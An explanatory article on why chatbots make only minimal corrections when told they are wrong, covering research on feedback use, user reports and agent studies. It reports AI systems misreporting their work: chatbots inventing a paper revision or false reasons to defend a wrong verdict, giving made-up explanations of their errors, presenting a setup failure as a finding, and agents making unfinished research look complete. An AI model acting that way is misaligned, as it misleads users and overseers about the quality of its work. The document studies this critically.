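# Why chatbots make minimal corrections when told their output is wrong

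## What a minimal correction is and how it can be recognised

A chatbot answers users with text from a large language model, a neural network that writes by predicting, piece by piece, which text should come next. When a user points out a mistake, the chatbot sometimes makes a minimal correction, a revision that changes no more than what the user criticised even though the error has a wider source. This source, the underlying error, is the mistaken rule, assumption or reading of the task that led to the visible mistake. While some revisions remove the whole fault, a minimal correction may change only the detail that the user named, or give a new reason for the same wrong conclusion, and so leave the underlying error in place.

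A model that corrects a wrong figure but keeps the rule that produced it may not have worked out why the figure was wrong. It may also have learned in training that small corrections satisfy people. These explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires a careful definition of a correction.

Suppose three goods cost 100, 200 and 50, and each price falls by 20% and then rises by 20%. A user asks for the final prices, and the chatbot reports that they are unchanged. The user replies only that the first figure should be 96. The user is right, because the fall takes 100 down to 80, and 20% of 80 adds back only 16. The two changes multiply each price by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the right figures are 96, 192 and 48. The chatbot's underlying error was to treat equal percentages as cancelling out, which made all three figures wrong, although the user mentioned only the first.

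### How a chatbot revises an answer

The model reads the conversation so far and writes a new answer from the first word, rather than editing its earlier one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers using its Claude models, describes the service as stateless, meaning that the program normally sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI describes requests to its own models in the same way. Both companies also offer to store the conversation so that the program doesn't have to resend it, but the model still needs the earlier turns as input. Each message has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", as Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* explains, and software joins the labelled messages into one text for the model to continue.

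That text is the context, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a "working memory", separate from the much larger body of text on which the company trained the model. In the price example, the context holds the question, the answer "unchanged" and the remark about 96, so the chatbot reads its own mistake before it tries again. The mistake can also come from elsewhere, because a programmer can write an earlier "assistant" message by hand. Researchers do this to give one model another model's errors.

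Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, put the process in a formula. If x is the task, y_t the current draft, v_t the report of what is wrong with it and h_t the history of earlier drafts and reports, then the next draft is a random draw:

y_{t+1} ~ π(· | x, y_t, v_t, h_t)

Here π stands for the model's probabilities over possible texts, given everything to the right of the bar. The formula doesn't limit the model to editing the old draft, so a new answer can resemble the old one closely or not at all.

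The context does not always include the working behind the first answer. Reasoning models write out extended working before they answer. Anthropic says its software keeps this working in the context by default for its newer large models and removes it for older ones. If the working has been removed, a model can find the reason for "unchanged" only by reconstructing it from the answer.

The complaint doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues a text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that models such as Claude learn nothing from their conversations with users. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that whatever the model picks up from the context disappears before the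 next conversation. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, are among the researchers trying to change this. For now, even a perfect correction of the prices applies only to the conversation in which it was made. If the user asks the same question in a new conversation, the answer will come from the same weights that produced the first one.

Complaints can still shape later versions of a model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes developers using human feedback to adjust a model's weights in large steps before release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-software company Cursor, describes smaller, more frequent steps, in which users' reactions become a training signal and a new version of the Composer model is released as often as every five hours.

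Developers do such training in three main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, which can include examples of a wrong answer followed by a corrected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Preference training moves the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher, and it often uses reinforcement learning. In the price example, a checker that has all three correct prices would reject 96, 200 and 50, but a hurried human rater who looks only at the first figure might approve them.

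### Four responses to one complaint

After the remark about 96, the chatbot might apologise, rephrase its answer and repeat that the prices are back where they began. It might correct only the first figure, or all three. Or it might correct all three and replace the rule, so that it also gets a new case right. For example, it would say that a price of 100 that falls by 50% and then rises by 50% ends at 75.

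| Response | Prices in the new answer | Answer to the new case |
|---|---|---|
| No real change | 100, 200, 50 | 100 |
| First figure corrected | 96, 200, 50 | probably 100 |
| All three corrected | 96, 192, 48 | could be 75, 96 or 100 |
| Rule revised | 96, 192, 48 | 75 |

An answer of 96, 200 and 50 is the plainest kind of minimal correction. It is also inconsistent, because it applies one rule to the first price and another to the other two. Changing it to 96, 192 and 48 requires propagation, which is carrying a correction through to every other part of the answer that depends on it.

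Three correct figures do not establish that the rule has changed. The chatbot could have noticed that 96 is 4% less than 100 and taken 4% off the other two prices without asking where the 4% came from. That gives 192 and 48, which are both correct, but in the new case the same shortcut gives 96, which is badly wrong. The new case is a better test partly because the user has not supplied its answer. A model that has been given the answer can reach it without sound reasoning. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gave models a wrong answer and asked for the reasoning that could have led a student to it. The models often solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer. One derived 18 and arbitrarily changed the computation to produce 36; another found 10 and subtracted something to get 4. The user's complaint likewise gave the chatbot a figure to reach,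 96, although that figure was correct.

A small correction can be enough. If the chatbot had used the right rule but typed 69 instead of 96, it would only have needed to change that figure. Rewriting the other prices would have been over-editing, which means changing more of an answer than the error requires. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes real model output with one error that needed a small correction and another that needed a larger one. In the first, the model correctly multiplied 4, 6 and 8 to get 192, but gave the remainder on division by 7 as 1 instead of 3, so only the last step needed to change. The second problem involved counting the different whole numbers produced by rounding down the powers of −5/8. The model first assumed that the powers keep falling, and concluded that there are infinitely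 many such numbers. On its second attempt, it recognised that the powers alternate between positive and negative while shrinking in size, and answered three. This correction had to change the assumption because every later step depended on it.

### What the size of an edit can show

Researchers often want to know how much a model changed across thousands of revisions, and for that they need a number. The edit distance ratio is the usual choice. Kumar and colleagues define it as the edit distance between two answers divided by their combined length. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For answers A and B:

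ratio = d(A, B) / (|A| + |B|)

Identical answers score 0. Two answers of equal length with nothing in common score 0.5, if a substitution counts as one change.

The ratio of changed words to total words in both versions can misrepresent how much a chatbot has corrected. If the chatbot answers "The final prices are 100, 200 and 50" and then replaces 100 with 96, it has made one change across sixteen words, a ratio of about 0.06. Correcting all three figures gives 0.19. Rewriting the answer as "After both changes every price is back where it started" replaces every word and gives 0.56, yet the claim is the same and still false. If the first answer had included its rule, "The 20% rise applies to the original price", changing "original" to "reduced" would correct the underlying error, but the ratio for that sentence would again be about 0.06.

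Because the ratio measures only wording, it should be paired with a measure of correctness. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing two older models' first and second attempts at programming problems and looking at the cases where the second attempt was wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, had changed almost nothing (a ratio of 0.05 or less) in 93% of these cases, against 32% for the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash. The 93% figure is good evidence that Qwen hardly revises. But about two thirds of Gemini's failures came after larger edits.

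Newer models also make large edits without fixing the fault. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2 to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline questions on other subjects. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, the model answered instead of declining, and feedback identified that fault. In each revision, the model still argued that painting matters and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. It failed the same requirement on all five attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback on the same task, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

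A better measure compares the size of the edit with the improvement it produced. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) uses a gain-to-edit ratio, which divides the improvement in an automatic translation quality score by the amount of rewording. In the setting with the most revisions, the system altered 580 of 1,012 sentences. The median ratio was slightly positive (+0.0048), but the mean was negative (−0.0019) because a minority of large rewrites gained little or did harm. Jiang and colleagues measure the fault directly in their tests of text length, by comparing the number of words the feedback asked the model to add or remove with the number it did add or remove. A model that rewords a whole paragraph without changing its length scores zero. For the prices, the equivalent is to count how many of the three figures are right and then ask about the 50%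 case.

### Kinds of feedback

Feedback is any message that tells the model about a fault in its answer, whether from a user, a test or another model. What we can learn from a poor revision depends partly on how much information the feedback contained.

Binary feedback indicates only that the answer is wrong. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), it consists of the words "The answer is wrong!" Other feedback locates the fault, such as "the first figure is wrong". A fuller message explains the fault, for example that the 20% rise applies to the reduced price. For its richer feedback, *Feedback Friction* had a model identify the wrong step and explain how to reach the right answer without revealing it. The user's remark about 96 does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it locates one fault and supplies the right value but explains nothing.

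In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested these differences in one experiment on AI agents, models that act through software tools. They saved the state of a task just after an agent made an error. Then they let other models continue from that point with no help, with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, with the location of that action, or with a description of the error and guidance on repairing it. Because the error stays the same, any difference in the outcome comes from the help.

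In self-correction without feedback, by contrast, the model revises its answer without being told whether it is wrong. Kumar and colleagues told the model that "there might be an error in the solution above". The model receives that sentence after both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is wrong.

A minimal correction is easiest to interpret when the feedback is both correct and complete. The remark about 96 is correct but incomplete, so a chatbot that leaves 200 and 50 in place has at least done what the user literally asked. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by having a program report every remaining fault after each draft, down to the exact number of words to add or delete, so incomplete feedback can't explain a model's continued failure. However, fuller feedback makes success harder to interpret. Once the user has explained that the rise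 applies to the reduced price, three correct figures show that the model can apply a rule, but are little evidence of whether it could have found the rule unaided.

### Three ways a correction can fall short

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and producing a corrected answer. Ryo Kamoi, a researcher interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, says detection is the bottleneck when nobody comments on the answer. When a user complains, the model no longer has to detect the error, but locating and correcting it can still go wrong in three ways.

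The model may fail to find the source of the error. It may attribute the wrong price to a slip in the first calculation, when the fault lies in the earlier idea that equal percentages cancel. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models searching their own unstructured working for an error tended to place it later than the reference models did and missed the root cause. New attempts that started from the chosen point then often kept the faulty step.

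The model may also identify the source of the error but not use it to correct the answer. It writes that the rise applies to the reduced price, and then lists 96, 200 and 50. Dokme and colleagues observed something close to this in a set of 18 errors from telecom tasks, although they supplied the diagnosis themselves. Given a description of the error and repair guidance, the model gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error to the user in 61% of runs and corrected it in none. The researchers had already carried out a working fix for each error, and Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 18 with the same help.

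The last possibility is that the model never looks for the cause of the error. It replaces 100 with 96, as the user said, and nothing prompts it to trace where the 100 came from. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) makes this plausible. It found that models left simple errors standing in their own answers but corrected the same errors when they appeared in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

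Two further checks would help to separate the three causes in the price example. A user can ask the chatbot why 100 was wrong, and can show the same model the original calculation in a new conversation as somebody else's work. A model that misdiagnoses the fault both times has probably not found the source. If it explains the fault correctly but still leaves 200 and 50 unchanged, it has trouble applying the explanation. If it spots the fault at once when the work is presented as somebody else's, it probably never looked for the fault in its own. The test is imperfect, because asking "why" may prompt a search that the original complaint did not, and a model's later explanation may not describe how it reached the first answer.

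## What users and experts report from real conversations and work

In *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*, the set theorist Asaf Karagila describes a long argument with the chatbot about one of his own proofs. The chatbot gave up its reasons one after another but kept its conclusion. Karagila then tried a new conversation, which can help show whether a mistake comes from what the model has learned or from what it has just read.

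### A flaw that moved

The proof, which Karagila wrote with Moti Gitik and Yair Hayut, concerns inaccessible cardinals and measurable cardinals, two kinds of very large infinite number. Under the standard axioms of set theory, the smallest measurable cardinal can't also be the smallest inaccessible one. Under weaker axioms the two can coincide. The theorem is that if they do, there must be an "inner model", a smaller universe of sets inside the full one, in which the cardinal ranks high on a scale called the Mitchell order. The paper had held up under scrutiny, and a publisher had accepted it.

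Karagila nevertheless gave the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 a link to the paper and asked where the mistake was in the "incorrect proof". ChatGPT answered that the result would need a much stronger assumption, and that the best known result was a weaker one from an earlier paper. Both the earlier paper and its result were real. When Karagila asked for clarification, ChatGPT went through the proof and said the flaw was in a step where the cardinal is both the smallest measurable and the smallest inaccessible inside a particular inner model. The paper contains no such step, and couldn't, because that inner model obeys the standard axioms.

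Karagila pointed out that the proof relied instead on repeated use of a theorem called the Mitchell covering lemma. ChatGPT agreed, but said the mistake was "subtler" and lay in how the proof applied the lemma. From then on, it insisted that the proof did not produce the sequence of measures its conclusion required. (A measure here is a way of sorting the subsets of a cardinal into large and small.) To defend this claim, ChatGPT denied a basic fact about the Mitchell order, which is that a cardinal ranks above α if a suitable measure on it counts the set of smaller cardinals of rank α or more as large. Karagila cited definitions and theorems, but ChatGPT kept defending its claim until his free allowance ran out.

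If ChatGPT had really concluded that the proof was wrong because of the step about the inner model, it should have reconsidered that conclusion when its objection to the step failed. Instead, it looked for another flaw. This was a minimal correction because it replaced one bad reason with another and kept the underlying error, which was the assumption that the proof had a flaw.

Karagila himself had led ChatGPT to believe that the proof contained a mistake, though. He rebutted its reasons, but his account doesn't show him telling it that the proof was sound. A chatbot that accepts its user's claim that there is a mistake will naturally keep looking when one candidate fails, as a student might if a teacher had set the exercise. So the exchange is better evidence that ChatGPT can keep a false premise after every argument for it has failed than that it ignores direct correction.

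On another day, Karagila opened a temporary chat, which kept the model from drawing on his past conversations, and asked for an analysis of the proof without suggesting that anything was wrong. ChatGPT did what he calls an "okayish job" and reported that the proof seemed to hold up. This makes it hard to blame the original verdict on a simple inability to follow the paper. But the new chat lacked both the false premise and the pages in which ChatGPT had already argued that the proof was flawed.

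The premise was probably enough to produce the first wrong answer, since ChatGPT had not yet written anything to be consistent with. It is less clear whether the premise or its own earlier answers made it persist. Karagila could have separated the two causes by telling ChatGPT, in the same conversation, that the word "incorrect" had been a test. If it had still defended the flaw, its earlier answers would be the likelier cause. He would have needed to run each version several times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same text.

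Karagila also tried Google's Gemini. In its "thinking" mode, Gemini 3 judged the proof probably correct but attributed a wrong claim to the website MathOverflow. When he asked for a reference, it replaced the claim with a related one that was true. The "Pro" mode did worse, reporting a mistake in a Lemma 3.2 that the paper does not contain. When he pointed this out, Gemini replied that the authors had removed the lemma in a revision. When he challenged it again, it placed the mistake in a different result, which he had not asked about, and conceded that the one he had asked about seemed correct.

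The invented revision is a clear example of a minimal correction. When told that the lemma did not exist, Gemini changed only as much of its account as it needed to fit that fact. It did drop its main verdict when challenged a second time, which ChatGPT never did in the original chat.

### What chatbots do after a complaint

Karagila could recognise each bad argument because he had helped to write the paper. Most users know less about the subject and complain about simpler things. In a master's thesis from Nijmegen, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) looked for such complaints in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. The Allen Institute for AI gathered them between April 2023 and April 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now very old, if they agreed to have their chats recorded.

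Erdal kept English conversations that had at least six turns and no blocks of code, then removed those with a high share of toxic messages, which left 97,729. He looked for exchanges in which the user objected to an error, received a reply and still wasn't satisfied. He found four by searching for objections with words such as "actually" and "wrong", and a fifth by browsing. In all five, the chatbot tended to apologise near the start of its reply, so he searched for two apologies in a row. Of the 161 matches, 19 were relevant, which brought the total to 24. He analysed six of these turn by turn, using the methods that linguists apply to human conversation.

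One of the six began when a user asked GPT-3.5 for a paragraph on *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case that established a patient's right to refuse treatment. The chatbot wrote that Nancy B. was a woman whom doctors had sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case and got the same story. Less than a minute later, in a new conversation, the chatbot described a 17-year-old with cancer whose parents, as Jehovah's Witnesses, refused to let her have blood transfusions.

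This time the user replied that the case was about the right to withdraw medical care. The chatbot apologised, agreed and invented a third story, in which Nancy B. was in a persistent vegetative state and her husband wanted her feeding tube removed. This version had the right subject but still got the central fact wrong, because in the actual case the decision was the patient's own. The user had to correct the chatbot twice more.

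Karagila's new conversation removed a false premise and with it the error, but the new conversation about the court case only replaced one invention with another. This suggests that GPT-3.5 had no reliable knowledge of the case. Reflecting on its first answer would not have supplied the facts, but the model could have corrected the underlying error by saying that it didn't know the case.

A user who wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop had the same problem with web links. The chatbot gave a link that didn't work, then another, and the user asked it to try Acer's Japanese site. It apologised and gave a link to that site, but that link was wrong too. The user gave up with the remark that became the title of the thesis. In its last reply the chatbot suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. The complaints only led it to offer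 different addresses that it still couldn't vouch for.

At least one complaint in the thesis led to a good revision. When a user asked whether the asteroid Perdix was number 8758 and not 11195, GPT-4 corrected the number at once and used the right one for the rest of the conversation. But when the user asked why it had said 11195 and whether it had hallucinated (stated a falsehood as fact), GPT-4 denied hallucinating and blamed "an error in the information provided", which doesn't explain the mistake. Several questions later, it said it might have mixed up two pieces of information. That may well be true, but it was a guess, because GPT-4 had no record of how it had produced the number.

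Erdal calls this "performative accountability". The chatbot gives the kind of explanation the user's question invites, whether or not it has access to the cause. He cites an experiment by the researchers Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot wrongly said that 9791 is not a prime number. When asked if it was sure, it apologised, claimed to have re-evaluated the question and gave the right answer. When asked a second time, it apologised again and returned to the wrong answer. "Are you sure?" gave it no new information about the number, but it claimed to have examined the question further both times. An apology and an account of what went wrong are therefore poor evidence that a model has found its error, at least in models of that generation.

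We can't tell from the thesis how often any of this happened, because Erdal selected conversations in which the trouble continued after the first reply. This excluded users who got a good correction and moved on. He also left out programming, where a user can run the revised answer and see whether it works.

### Bugs that come back

Programmers make a similar complaint. In late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were new, one online commenter described what happens when you point out bugs in a chatbot's solution to a programming puzzle. You point out bugs A and B, and it fixes both. You then point out C, and it fixes C but reintroduces A, with a self-congratulatory message that the program now works.

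Suppose a program for ranking runners crashes when the list is empty, counts the last runner twice and puts tied runners in the wrong order. The chatbot fixes the first two bugs. To fix the third, it rewrites the sorting code and leaves out the check for an empty list, so the crash returns. The chatbot deals with the latest complaint and treats the earlier ones as settled, but every later version must still avoid the earlier bugs. Unlike in the court case, where it lacked the facts, the chatbot has already fixed the crash once and has the whole history of the bug in the conversation.

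The commenter guessed that larger models can keep track of more of their own corrected mistakes at once, and that this kind of failure would stop within about a year. The commenter expected a new version of a chatbot to handle the same puzzle, but thought more bugs or a harder puzzle might bring the failure back. Another participant suggested that the remaining failures would be harder to notice and probably more serious.

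That year is now almost up. The forecast seems plausible for short puzzles, given how much better models have become at well-defined programming. But a fair test would need to give new models the old puzzles, with the same complaints in the same order. Otherwise any success could come from an easier puzzle, and any failure could count as one of the harder cases the commenter allowed for. The commenter was also describing chatbots without tools. A coding agent that reruns the test for A after fixing C can detect that A has returned, so it may do better even if the underlying model is no better at remembering its corrections.

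### Longer pieces of work

Work that takes days gives a model many chances to revise, often with nobody watching. Epoch AI, a group that researches AI progress, has tested models on tasks from its staff's work. In the first round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

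Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back each piece of work if a colleague had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

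GPT-6 Astra missed an underlying error in a pilot experiment it was running on other models. It had set the limit on how much text they could write too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who saw that many empty results would normally suspect the set-up first.

Epoch published a second round in November, with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none of the six models met the standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

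Astra's misreading of its pilot experiment shows a failure to detect an error rather than a minimal correction, because nobody told Astra that its text limit was too low. Astra might have rerun the experiment properly after a single remark from a colleague. Epoch's rule against human help makes the study a clean test of whether a model can replace an employee, but it also means the study provides little evidence about how the models respond to criticism.

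Another study, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, did include criticism. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents had written. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* adds that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra as a check. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

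Both agents had to submit drafts for review as they worked, to another AI agent and several outside reviewing tools. These reviews identified many of the problems the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

This is a minimal correction on the scale of a whole research project. If a reviewer objects that an experiment can't support its conclusion, adding a caveat makes the paper more honest but leaves the experiment just as weak. Sometimes an author has no money or time left to do more, but these agents had spent less than half of their budget, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline. They also had reviews that identified the problem, although not all the reviews agreed. One tool recommended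 accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has likewise described agents making unfinished work look successful.

One of the human reviewers, David Africa, complained that the prose was so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. Repeatedly answering criticism with caveats would produce that kind of prose. But there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have favoured their own approach.

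### Why such reports are hard to generalise from

People write about chatbots when something striking happens. Karagila's argument with ChatGPT made a good story partly because it went on for so long. He might not have written about it if ChatGPT had admitted at the second message that it could find no mistake. Erdal's search also favored striking cases, by design. Estimating how often chatbots make minimal corrections would require collecting every complaint in a large sample of conversations, including those that led to a good revision, and checking each revision against the facts.

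Users also rarely report everything that shaped a chatbot's answer, which can depend on hidden instructions from the company, saved memories of earlier chats, how long the model works before answering and the software around it. The software can make a large difference. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, cites results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with one software set-up and 70.3% with the standard one. Two users who describe the "same" chatbot may be using systems that differ at least that much.

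The same post collects conflicting user opinions of GPT-6.2 Astra from the days after its release. At the media company Every, nobody who tried the model switched back to it. One researcher found that it consistently fixed problems introduced by another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and another user said it had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Opus. These people gave the model different jobs, so they could all be right. None of the comments shows how the model responds when a user tells it that it is wrong.

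Reports also go out of date quickly. One user quoted by thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra almost unusable for mathematics at first, because it refused to do what he asked, but good after an update. Epoch's October results were for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and by mid-November it was testing the successors of both. Karagila wrote about earlier models that nobody had yet obtained a serious result by asking ChatGPT to prove something from scratch, which is no longer true. Erdal's conversations are older still. The Allen Institute has since released a larger collection of 4.8 million conversations, with models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, and his search for double apologies would be easy to repeat on it. But newer chatbots may not apologise in the same words, so a search based on GPT-3.5's wording could miss cases where a later model carries on with the same mistake.

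## Experiments in which the model receives accurate feedback

Users' complaints can be vague, incomplete or wrong, and Karagila's argument with ChatGPT began with a false premise. Researchers can avoid this by asking the model questions whose answers they know and basing their feedback on those answers. If the model still fails to correct itself, poor feedback is less likely to be the cause.

### Ten attempts at the same question

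The experiment in *Feedback Friction* uses two models. A solver model answers a question, and if the answer is wrong, a feedback model that has the correct answer explains the mistake. The solver then tries again with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its context. This repeats until the solver answers correctly or has made ten attempts. A filter replaces the correct final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appears in the feedback, so the solver can't just copy it.

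The experiments used nine tasks. Seven were existing benchmarks covering competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA) and multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA, a graduate-level science test). The other two were multiplying five-digit numbers and a variant in which the solver had to treat the numbers as hexadecimal (base 16). The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are now old.

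Fuller feedback raised scores more than binary feedback did. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, gains of 26.7 and 10.6 points over binary feedback. But scores typically rose over the first two to four attempts and then improved more slowly. Even the best models finished 15 to 25% below what the researchers call the target accuracy on AIME, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. No model scored above 20% on the hexadecimal task.

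The target accuracy is the score a solver would get if it made full use of the feedback it received. It can be below 100% because some of the feedback was bad. *Feedback Friction* gives no formula for the target, but relates it to a classification of the problems that remained unsolved. Presumably the target counts the problems the model solved plus those it failed despite sound feedback. If a model solved 80 problems out of 100 and failed another 13 despite sound feedback, its target would be 93%.

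### What the researchers counted as resistance

The researchers used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to classify the unsolved problems from the record of attempts and feedback. It attributed each failure to the solver not using good feedback (which the researchers call feedback resistance), to faulty feedback, or to another cause. The researchers did this only for Claude 3.7 and published results for four tasks.

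| Task | Resistance, Claude 3.7 | Resistance, Claude 3.7 with extended working |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

Two people checked 50 errors from each task, and o4-mini's labels agreed with theirs 96% of the time. Most of the other failures came from faulty feedback, which was more common on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA (25 to 31%) than on GPQA and AIME (0 to 14%). The feedback model had a full worked solution for GPQA and AIME, but only the final answer for the other two. So a model that has the right answer can still give bad advice about how to reach it.

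The figures of 100% cover few cases, because AIME 2024 has 30 questions and Claude with extended working got about half of them right on its first attempt. The word "resistance" also suggests that the model could have used the feedback and didn't, but a model may acknowledge that a step is wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. The researchers let o4-mini label a problem as too complicated for the model, but the published figures don't show that label separately.

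One of the paper's examples of resistance is also debatable. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answered wheat, citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The feedback was to look for the crop that was "actually the catalyst" and to review the historical timeline, but it included no evidence against wheat. Scout repeated its answer and its reason. Wheat is a defensible answer, since Borlaug's work in Mexico began in the 1940s, about two decades before the best-known high-yielding rice. Still, the feedback implied that wheat would be marked wrong.

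Multiple-choice questions provide clearer evidence, because a model can use the feedback without understanding the subject. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would answer correctly by its fourth attempt. With binary feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached only about 86% accuracy after ten attempts. Models often kept choosing the same one or two options even after those options had been rejected.

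Repeating an answer when asked for a new one is less than a minimal correction. It may be excusable here, because nobody told the solver that the feedback was always right, and a chatbot that dropped its answer whenever a user objected would be worse in many conversations. But if a model keeps its answer because it judges the feedback to be wrong, its reply should state this and defend the answer.

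The researchers then tried to stop the models from repeating wrong answers. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did little by itself. They next had Llama 4 Scout and Maverick write 25 answers in each round, discarded those that repeated an earlier wrong answer, and picked one of the rest at random. This raised scores on both multiple-choice and open questions, though not to the target. Some of the gain on multiple-choice questions is automatic because fewer options remain. On open questions, the model still had to produce the right answer among its 25, so in some cases it could find the answer but kept returning to an old one, perhaps because the failed answers were still in its context.

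The researchers also tested several explanations for the plateaus, and the results supported none of them:

- **Confidence.** They measured how probable the model had found the words of its first answer. On the multiplication problems, more confident answers were no harder to correct.
- **Familiarity.** They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a model had met the people and things in a PopQA question. Familiar subjects showed no consistent difference.
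- **Complexity.** Problems that needed more steps of reasoning were hardly more likely to defeat the feedback.
- **Unusually hard questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

The last result makes it unlikely that a few impossible questions or errors in the answer key caused most of the failures. The confidence test is weaker evidence, because a model can assign a high probability to its own wording without strong grounds for the answer.

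### Which requests a revision meets

*Feedback Friction* scores an answer as right or wrong, so it can't register a revision that fixes two faults out of three. Yen and colleagues looked inside the revisions, using 16 newer models that include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their measure, Seq@K, is the share of tasks that a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. They compare it with Pass@K, the share solved in K independent attempts. If x is the task, y_t the attempt and f_t the feedback on it, the two differ only in what the model reads before it writes:

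Pass@K: y_t ~ π(· | x)

Seq@K: y_t ~ π(· | x, y_1, f_1, …, y_{t−1}, f_{t−1})

A second attempt can succeed by luck, so experiments need to compare revisions made after feedback with fresh attempts made without it. If the fresh attempts do equally well, the feedback hasn't helped.

The experiments used seven sets of tasks, covering instruction following (AdvancedIF), specialist knowledge and rules (two parts of CLBench), medical advice, research reports and programming. Besides binary feedback, the model received two more detailed forms. Raw feedback consisted of the checker's results, such as the failed tests or the verdict on each requirement. The other form was a critique written by another model, or by the same model in a separate role. This critic sometimes had the rubric, the list of requirements used for grading.

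Good feedback made a large difference. On 30 AdvancedIF tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved half in five independent attempts and all of them in five attempts with raw feedback. On the specialist-knowledge part of CLBench, Opus 4.7 solved 7% in independent attempts and 50% with critiques based on the rubric. Its score with critiques rose from 0% to 17%, 27%, 47% and 50% over the five attempts, so it was still making good use of feedback at the fourth. Across 26 pairings of a model with a set of tasks, the gain from feedback had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the gain from extra independent attempts, so a model that often succeeds by trying again isn't necessarily good at using criticism.

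The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 list every request in the feedback and judge whether the next attempt met it. Of 842 revisions, 22% met none of the remaining requests, 34% met at least one in full or in part but not all, and 44% met all of them. No humans labelled the revisions. Claude Sonnet independently labelled a sample and put 80% of those revisions in the same category.

GPT-5.2's side-job adviser kept recommending new jobs and never declined the question, so its revisions did nothing the feedback asked for. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in a subtler way while acting as a strength coach for women aged 18 to 70. A 20-year-old who played on a men's netball team asked for a chest training plan, and DeepSeek rightly refused, but the rubric required it to give the user's gender as the reason. It reworded the refusal in every revision and still cited the netball team, so it failed all five times.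 The critic asked leading questions instead of giving instructions, and many readers would have accepted the refusal, but DeepSeek still kept changing its wording when the feedback was about its reason.

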